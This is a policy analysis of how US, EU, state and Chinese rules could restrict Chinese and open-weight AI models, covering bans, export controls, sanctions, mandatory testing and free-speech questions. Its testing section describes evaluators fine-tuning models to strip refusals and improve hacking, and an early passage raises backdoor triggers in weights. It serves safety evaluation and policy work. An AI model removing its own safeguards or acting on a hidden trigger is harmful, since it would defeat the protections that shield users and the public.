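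Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service, which stores data in China and collects personal information when people open accounts. He also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but IBTimes UK reports that the research he cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. An agency that ran the weights on its own servers would avoid the app and the Chinese servers, yet the order covers that use too. The risk of a trigger planted in the weights might justify this, but the evidence in the order doesn't show one.

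DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer Mullin named, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. The order therefore doesn't stop an agency from using Cursor's Composer 2, which Anysphere built on a version of Kimi. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

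### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a much broader bill in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, exports of American AI to China, and joint research. Downloading a Chinese model could have counted as importing it, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill had not become law by October 2026. That month, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no broad ban on the commercial use of Chinese models.

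Most other bills deal only with the AI that the government buys and uses. In June 2025 John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in the House, and senators from both parties introduced a matching bill. The bill would require the council that recommended the DeepSeek order to publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would require agencies to remove anything on it unless they obtained an exception. This would be faster than investigating one developer at a time. Moolenaar was still asking for a government-wide ban in November 2026.

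On 1 October 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. It would ban federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern" and of software that relies on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Anysphere could not sell Composer 2, which relies on such a model, to the Treasury, but it could still sell it to private buyers such as banks.

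The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contains the most detailed ban. Zhou reports that section 1651 would require the Pentagon to prohibit models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. It would also cover any model "substantially derived" from theirs, whether by fine-tuning, compression, merging with another model or training a new model on their outputs.

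This bill has the best chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. The final text was still to come on 4 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, so negotiators could still change or drop section 1651. They had agreed to add three bills limiting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

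Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino also want to restrict some private companies' use of Chinese models. Their November report recommends removing the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Yeni Şafak reported that Congress had enacted none of the report's 12 recommendations. Their investigation didn't establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or data leak at Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash, the three companies it examined.

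Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report's account of security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have flaws that ordinary tests miss. He found it reassuring that DoorDash told the committees it treats all model output as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. He is much keener on the report's recommendation to build American open models.

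### Supply-chain rules and the Entity List

The Commerce Department already has a power that could apply to private users. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2019 lets it block transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the transactions pose an unacceptable security risk. It used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese software in cars.

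According to the Axios report that Zhang summarises, in the summer of 2025 the department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. Other officials blocked the draft. The text never became public, so it isn't clear whether the rules would have banned companies from using the models or only from selling access to them.

Commerce's ban on Kaspersky software prohibited new sales in the United States and then updates to existing copies, but it didn't penalise customers who kept using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most customers had a strong reason to replace it. K3, however, will work as well in five years as it does today. A similar ban would keep American companies from getting Moonshot's later models, but to end the use of K3, the department would have to prohibit using it.

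Such a rule might not survive in court. The 2019 order relies on an emergency powers law that exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges cited this exemption when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. Companies could argue that published weights are informational materials too.

Officials have also considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts what companies can export to a listed organisation but doesn't stop them from buying its products or downloading its files. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) overstates the legal effect when it says that listing the laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence.

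Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 but has continued to publish weights. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July attack. The House Homeland Security Committee itself notes that Zhipu is on the list and that its newest weights are publicly available.

Listing Moonshot would still have some effect, because American suppliers would need a licence to send it controlled chips, software or technical information, and some customers would avoid a company with that label. The National Law Review warns that a US company can risk breaking export rules just by dealing with a Chinese model. For example, an engineer who pastes controlled designs into Moonshot's online service may be exporting them to China. Using a copy of K3 on the company's own servers would not send the designs to Moonshot.

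In June 2026 the US government held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms it considered security risks, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Zhou found that by October the government hadn't blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation.

The department has been more willing to act on chips. A rule it announced in November requires suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only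 at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible one, because a developer needs them to train its next model and can't download them.

### Sanctions and rules for hosting providers

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies, but only if the administration found them guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. The strictest kind of sanction freezes a company's assets in the United States and bars Americans from doing business with it without the Treasury's permission.

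The US government could use a law, in force since January 2023, that provides for sanctions on foreign companies involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. It would have to explain why answers that Anthropic sells to millions of customers are trade secrets. It might have a stronger case for the parts of a model's reasoning that Anthropic deliberately hides from users. The president could also use the broader emergency powers law, which doesn't require proof that anyone stole a trade secret.

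Sanctions would affect K3 more than an Entity List designation would. K3's licence requires large hosting providers to have an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions would prohibit them from making or continuing one, so many American providers would probably have to drop the model. It is less clear whether people who already had a free copy could keep using it. Moonshot would still own rights in the weights, so a cautious lawyer might advise against using them without permission from the Treasury. By mid-November the government had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

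Another option was an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. No such order has appeared. An executive order can't create new duties for private companies on its own, so the president would have to rely on powers Congress has already granted or ask Congress for new ones.

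Even with those powers, rulemaking can be slow. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The department took three years to propose detailed rules.

### Discouraging companies without a ban

The government can also discourage the use of Chinese models without a binding rule. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI who earlier helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, described how this might work: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." The Decoder presents his remark as a prediction of what the administration would do. This approach would also suit OpenAI, which competes with the Chinese models.

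Suppose a bank could save $60,000 a year by using K3 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same saving at list prices as the firm with a million enquiries a month. If a sudden ban would cost the bank $600,000 in new testing and lost work, a 10% chance of a ban each year would cancel out the saving. The bank would also have to explain its choice to regulators, which official warnings make harder even though they aren't binding. In their September advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said Beijing was probably aware of the practice, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

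Ball didn't want the risk to be so great that large cloud companies stopped offering Chinese models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". This balance is difficult to strike because the same warning that makes a bank give up K3 may also worry a cloud company with many government customers, while a startup with no regulator may ignore it.

In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a similar plan, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule.

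Moolenaar welcomed the plan. Airbnb, one of the companies it would affect, responded that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used its few Chinese models only through American providers. A short label on a website might not mention those providers, so a customer who saw "Chinese AI" could assume that Airbnb was sending personal data to China.

David Sacks, who opposes restrictions on open models, suggested that developers' technical defences against distillation could reduce the need for government intervention, according to Zhou. Better defences might settle the complaint about copying, but they wouldn't make a Chinese model's code more secure or reduce American dependence on it.

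Deliberate uncertainty conflicts with Sacks's wish to free American developers from regulation, because it burdens the companies that build on these models. It is also harder to challenge than a published regulation, because companies can't ask a court to overturn a hint that one may be coming.

Disagreements within the administration help explain why it has done so little about commercial use of Chinese models. Some officials want to keep the models out of the American economy, while others worry that restrictions would hurt innovation or relations with Beijing. They can agree more easily on disclosure and warnings than on a ban.

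### What would reach a startup's copy of Kimi K3

A hypothetical US startup sells insurers software for drafting replies to customers. It downloaded K3, fine-tuned it on old correspondence and runs it on eight chips rented from an American cloud company. Its revenue is well below $20 million a year, so it has no separate agreement with Moonshot. The table shows how each measure would affect the startup, and what would change if it rented its chips from a foreign company instead.

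| Measure | On an American cloud | With a foreign host |
|---|---|---|
| Order against DeepSeek | no effect | no effect |
| Section 1651 or the China FIREWALL Act | can't sell the product to the agencies covered | same |
| Moonshot on the Entity List | can keep using K3, but can't send Moonshot controlled technology | same |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | can't do business with Moonshot; use of the existing copy is legally uncertain | same |
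| Official warnings | no legal effect, but cautious customers may leave | same |
| Compulsory disclosure | may have to name K3 on its website | same |
| Order on hosting providers | depends on whether renting out chips counts as hosting | probably no effect |
| Supply-chain rule | could prohibit the use of K3 | still prohibited, but harder to detect |

Only a supply-chain rule or strict sanctions could plausibly force the startup to stop using K3. Section 1651 and the China FIREWALL Act would limit who it could sell to. That might be enough to make it switch models if it hoped to sell to the Pentagon, but would matter much less if it sold only to insurers.

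The effect of an order on hosting providers would depend on how the government defined them. If it covered only companies that sell access to Chinese models, it would apply to Databricks but not to the startup's cloud company, which just rents out chips. Extending it to everyone who rents out chips would be a much bigger step, because a cloud company doesn't normally see what its customers run. It would have to inspect their files or make them promise not to use Chinese models.

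Moving to a foreign host would help the startup less than it might expect. As an American company, it would still be subject to sanctions and to any rule against using K3. Renting from an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt would probably not avoid a rule for hosting providers either. But the American government would have no direct control over a French or Singaporean host, and would find it harder to see what the startup was running there.

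The rule is meant to protect Americans' data, but the move could put the data of the startup's customers at greater risk. Their insurance correspondence would leave the United States and might end up with a provider that has weaker security. The startup could instead buy its own chips and keep everything in the country, but it would need a lot of money up front.

If the founders moved the whole company to Canada and kept selling to American insurers, US rules on the startup's own use of K3 might no longer apply. A supply-chain rule could still bar the insurers from buying the product, if they knew which model it used.

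### Copies already held and models of unclear origin

The congressional committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. Officials could find that equipment by visiting the phone companies that had bought it, but they have no complete list of who has K3. According to Uren, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. But the committees warn that such figures may "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they leave out private copies.

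A headline on *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true if enforcement means finding every copy. But a large company would probably obey even if the government couldn't inspect its servers, because dozens of employees might know about the model, auditors ask questions, and the penalties could be far greater than the money saved by using it. A ban could therefore remove Chinese models from most large American companies while missing many small ones. That would still reduce American dependence on Chinese models, though it would also impose the costs that opponents fear.

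Restrictions would be harder to enforce on models of unclear origin. Suppose a federal contractor buys a customer service program built on a model that the developer found online under an unfamiliar name. Someone had made the model by fine-tuning Qwen and removing every mention of Alibaba. When the contractor asks where the model came from, the developer honestly says it doesn't know. Investigators could compare the weights with Qwen's, but most contractors wouldn't have the skills or access to do so.

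The committees want an AI bill of materials, which would list the models and other components in a product, and standards for identifying where models come from. These measures would help honest suppliers find Chinese models in their own products. But the list is only as reliable as the information suppliers receive, so it can't reveal an origin that someone earlier in the supply chain has hidden.

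Ambiguous wording in the existing rules adds to the problem. The DeepSeek order covers products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This could mean only products that contain a DeepSeek model, or it could also include software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Under the broader reading, a contractor might have to ask about every programmer's tools, and the finished code would rarely show which tools they had used.

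Section 1651 could also affect American open models, because it covers models trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Sequoia Capital noted that the US company behind Inkling could lawfully learn from Kimi. If it did so on a large enough scale, the Pentagon might have to treat its model as Chinese. Zhou describes the test as whether a model is substantially derived from a restricted one, which leaves the threshold open to argument. A few million training examples from Kimi might be enough to count, while a few thousand might not.

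None of these measures would do much against people who already break the law. Rules that rely on American companies' compliance departments or on Pentagon contracts wouldn't affect a hacking group like Vapor Panda. A rule that made American cloud companies check their customers might catch some criminals who rent chips in the United States, whichever country's model they use, but others would rent chips elsewhere or use their own.

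## Rules for any open-weight release, whatever its origin

A rule for every open-weight release would depend on what a model can do rather than who made it, so it could cover dangerous American models that limits on Chinese models would miss. The United States has no such rule. Presidents of both parties have encouraged open-weight models, and the testing programme that the White House set up in August 2026 excludes them.

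### Federal support since 2024

In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. In July 2024 one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), advised the government to monitor powerful models for risks but not to restrict the publication of their weights for the time being (NTIA 2024). NTIA weighed marginal risks and benefits, so new evidence of serious harm could still have justified limits later.

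President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but also favoured openness. His AI Action Plan, published that July, left developers to decide whether to release their weights and proposed giving startups and universities better access to computing power. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the US government sees "geostrategic value" in advanced open-weight models. They argue that governments promoting such models have largely failed to address the risks.

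A House bill would write this support into law. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to identify what stops people from adopting American open models and to work with companies and startups to remove those barriers.

The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries. The sponsor's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), lists risks involving personal and company data, supply chains, accuracy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The department would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on cost, capability and use.

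As summarised, the bill bans nothing and doesn't require testing before a model's release. It counts a model as American if US persons developed it and made it available, which leaves some doubt about models like Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. A subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, but the full Energy and Commerce Committee does not appear to have voted on it.

### The testing framework of August 2026

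President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as NIST.

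Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order is voluntary and states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for publishing a model.

The administration finished the framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented it to AI companies behind closed doors the next day. Outsiders know about it only from unnamed people, who said in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett,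 2026) also reported an exemption for open models.

Chinese open-weight models fall outside the framework, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This fits Ramkumar's account, since a model like Kimi K3 is neither closed nor American. The report is probably right, but nobody can check it against the framework's text unless the White House publishes it.

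None of these reports gives an official reason for sparing Chinese models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest when he said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation". That might explain why American open models are exempt, but not why Chinese ones are.

A practical explanation seems more likely. The programme is voluntary, and a Chinese company has little reason to give an American intelligence agency its unreleased model. The government can also test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission once the weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.2. Chinese models can therefore still be tested despite the exemption, but too late to influence their release.

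The framework as reported covers closed models but exempts open-weight ones, even though developers can't switch those off after release. This makes sense only while open models are well below the frontier. Ramkumar's sources, as relayed by Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), said that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. For an open-weight model, that review would have to happen before the more capable version came out.

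Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that rejecting one doesn't mean open models should escape duties to reduce risk. This is close to Dario Amodei's position, and the exemption was a setback for his call for mandatory testing.

### How a mandatory test would work

Several proposals in Congress would require some form of risk assessment. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. Before releasing a model, they would have to publish the risks they assessed, the results and what they did in response. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation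 per day. As described there, the draft would require developers to disclose this information but not to get government approval before releasing a model.

The draft's sponsors later split it into separate bills and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. In September one sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators want to go further and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

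Regulators first have to decide which open-weight models a rule should cover. Revenue is a poor guide, because a company that gives away a very capable model may earn little from it. Training compute is easier to measure, but a compute threshold would miss a small model trained specifically for hacking. The best approach is probably to screen every large model with a quick test and fully test those that do well.

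A definition of harm helps testers decide what to look for. The Great American AI Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting without meaningful human oversight. Testers can't measure deaths directly, so they would have to choose tasks where success indicates that risk, such as taking over a simulated company network.

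A company shouldn't be the only one to test its own model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary agreements with developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft act would use licensed private auditors, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which AI companies would have a significant say. Secret government tests are harder for developers to train for, but outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair.

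Testers would then run the model as an attacker could, without the company's filters and with hacking tools, and try known ways of getting past its refusals. They would also fine-tune it, first to remove the refusals and then to improve its hacking. OpenAI did both kinds of fine-tuning with gpt-oss. Outside testers would need a copy of the weights or supervised access to the company's computers, and the company would have to trust them not to leak an unreleased model.

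The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects an ability. If a model can take over the simulated network in 10% of attempts, testers have a 73% chance of missing this ability with three attempts and a 4% chance with 30. The UK institute estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 would cost $46, so 30 attempts would cost about $1,400. Testing many versions of a model, or hiring biologists to judge its answers, would cost far more.

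Finally, testers would estimate the marginal risk by giving older open-weight models the same fine-tuning and comparing the results. Wallace and colleagues warned that comparing only with existing open models could miss a gradual build-up of risk.

If a model fails the test, the company could remove the dangerous knowledge and test again, publish a weaker version, or offer the full model only through a service with filters. If the danger came from specific software flaws the model had found, the company could delay publication until developers fixed them. *Responsibility follows control* would rarely stop a developer from publishing weights. It otherwise favors rules for whoever controls each decision, so a hosting provider, for example, could be responsible for its own filters.

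Tests before release could also encourage publication. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading developers from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent evaluation. American startups could then plan around those releases, which they can't do now. It isn't clear that antitrust protection would persuade a company like Anthropic to publish a model that competes with its own products.

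Even a careful test can miss what a model will later be able to do, because better tools can make the same model more capable months after its release. The developer of a closed model can test it again and add safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add them to copies that others have already downloaded. An open-weight model should therefore have to pass the test by a wider margin.

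### Objections to mandatory testing

A university group that fine-tunes a published model for medical research can't afford the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. A sensible rule would exempt the group from such tests unless its changes affected dangerous abilities. The Office of Rep. Obernolte lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the terms the draft act defines, so the act's sponsors evidently saw a need to distinguish small changes from large ones. Exempting all fine-tuning would go too far, because fine-tuning can also turn a harmless model into a hacking tool.

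Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. The law professor Farahany summarises an argument that some calls for regulation protect profitable business models more than the public, and that governments should gather evidence before restricting open weights. If a rule required developers to monitor every user, for example, even a harmless open-weight model could not comply. A rule based on measured capabilities would be fairer. Bessent's idea would make it easier for large companies to shape the rules if OpenAI and Anthropic had a say in testing their competitors' models.

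Supporters of openness can't simply wait for evidence of a catastrophe, because by then the weights would be public. Tests produce evidence before release, and a temporary requirement to test and report would produce more without banning anything.

The hardest objection is that some developers won't take part. An August commentary in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China's progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Mandatory tests wouldn't shut down American development if most models passed, but delays and legal costs could have a similar but milder effect.

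An American rule would prevent less harm if a foreign developer would otherwise be the first to release a model with a dangerous ability. If Moonshot releases one in March, stopping an American company from releasing a similar model in June has little benefit. The most capable open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the benefit of testing only American ones is fairly small. It would grow if American developers caught up, or if one of them released the weights of a leading closed model. The United States could require tests before an American host offers a Chinese model, but the model would still be available elsewhere.

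### Export rules before and after publication

Export controls generally can't stop a dangerous open-weight release, because they mostly don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. The controls do cover information as well as goods, as Cremean (2026) explains in a law review article, so a company may need a licence to send secret chip designs to a Chinese engineer. It doesn't need one to send a textbook on chip design, and published weights are treated the same way as the textbook.

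In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first export controls specifically for model weights. They applied to certain advanced closed models and excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former official Chris McGuire said the Trump administration wasn't enforcing these controls when it used a private letter to restrict access to Fable 5.

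Before a model's weights are published, the government has one company to deal with and one set of files to protect. It can require a licence to send the weights to a foreign buyer, and the company can refuse to send them. Uploading them to Hugging Face would make them available in every country, so the Commerce Department could try to stop a release with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The company could reply that the rules don't cover published technology, and it isn't certain who would win. It would be clearer to write a specific exception that keeps dangerous weights under the rules even when published, as the United States once did for encryption software.

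After publication, the government could still punish a developer that broke the rules, but it couldn't recall the copies. Just Security argued in an earlier commentary that controls on open models would destroy open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. It preferred to judge each model separately.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and relying more on companies that provide access to models. Hosting providers can act after a model is published, when customs officers can't, but neither can control private copies.

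### Whether weights are protected speech

An American developer could also challenge a licensing rule under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA, argued that the amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models.

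Supporters of this view often cite the encryption cases of the 1990s. At the time, the US government required a licence to put strong encryption software on the internet, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, sued for the right to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion so more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

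The ruling that survived is *Junger v. Daley*, which another appeals court issued in 2000. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful. Tech Policy Press draws almost the opposite lesson from the period, that export rules can cover intangible code. Both readings have some basis, since a court can recognise code as speech and still uphold a rule that restricts it.

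The comparison between source code and weights is weaker than it appears. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how his method works. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

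An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, given how developers make them and what they are made of. If so, restrictions would face the strictest test courts apply. Researchers can also learn a good deal from published weights, as the experiments on safeguards show, though they use software rather than reading the numbers.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment protection, but that a model's answers aren't well understood as one human communicating with another, and that safety laws can survive a constitutional challenge. This seems the most likely outcome in court. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted what the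 program did. The same reasoning could support a rule about whether a model can help make a virus, but not a rule about a model's political opinions.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues, without assuming either answer, that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law didn't protect it. For model weights, this would mean a short deadline, a published standard and an early hearing before a judge. A secret threshold chosen by the NSA's director would be hard to defend in such a hearing.

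Controls on encryption failed partly because a single capable programmer in any country could write the software. Training a frontier model takes far more money and many advanced chips, so governments have more opportunities to intervene before the model exists.

### European and state rules

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules that treat open models differently. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on their models. They are exempt from this if the weights, the model's architecture and information about its use are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

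The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Developers of systemic-risk models, including open-weight ones, must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

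Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active weight for each token. With 104 billion active weights, K3 would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the older Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and probably used at least as many for K3.

K3 would probably lose the exemption anyway because of its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission, as K3's does for large hosting providers. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 would qualify. A US transparency bill would exempt "fully open-source" models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. That wording raises the same question about models released without their training data.

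The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could remove K3 from official download pages in Europe but could not delete copies people have already downloaded. The rules also apply to developers based elsewhere that offer models in Europe, but collecting a fine from a company with no European office would be difficult.

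California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, does not exempt open-weight models or require approval before release. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers its disclosure rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risks they assessed. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights, but this requirement does not prevent them from publishing those weights.

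California's law covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. By the same rule of thumb, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens, or a very large amount of further training, to reach California's threshold. The law may therefore not cover K3, one of the most capable open-weight models in the world.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's closely and also has no exemption for open weights, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than California's 15 days. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The office of Democrat Lori Trahan, the draft act's other sponsor, told Saxena that the act would turn all three laws into federal rules. For three years, the act would also override state laws on how developers build models, so states might no longer be able to require tests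 before weights become public.

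## China's own limits on open-weight releases

An American testing rule would achieve more if Chinese companies also held back dangerous models. Until mid-2026, these companies released the weights of most of their best models. Since then, the Chinese government has proposed licences for exporting some weights, and several companies have begun to withhold models or remove abilities from them.

### Why Chinese companies published their weights

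Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese startups that they could attract investors and staff by giving away their models' weights. US chip controls also left them short of computing power, so they struggled to serve many users while training their next models. With open weights, foreign companies could run the models on their own chips. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that openness won foreign users' trust, though it cost the developers revenue.

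The Chinese government had reasons to encourage open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American export bans on computing hardware. Cheap Chinese models also undercut the prices of US companies. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) write that state support contributed substantially to the models' success, but they see no guarantee that it will continue.

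Chinese experts were already worried about misuse. In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator released a non-binding framework on AI safety. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the framework about abuse of open-source models. The framework also added chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covered. When President Xi spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for "open source and openness", but his next point was about security and control. Webster thinks the government hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

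### The Commerce Ministry's draft

Reuters reported in early July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea to the US controls on Anthropic's models a month earlier. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

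On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The banned exports would include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*.

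Under the licensing rules, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a covered large language model, which includes its weights, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk reads the rules as covering any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has "global leading capability".

The first condition wouldn't affect any existing Chinese model, since the largest training run had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had at least 2 trillion parameters. The parameter condition covers models like K3, which need far less computation to train than their size suggests. But a developer could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

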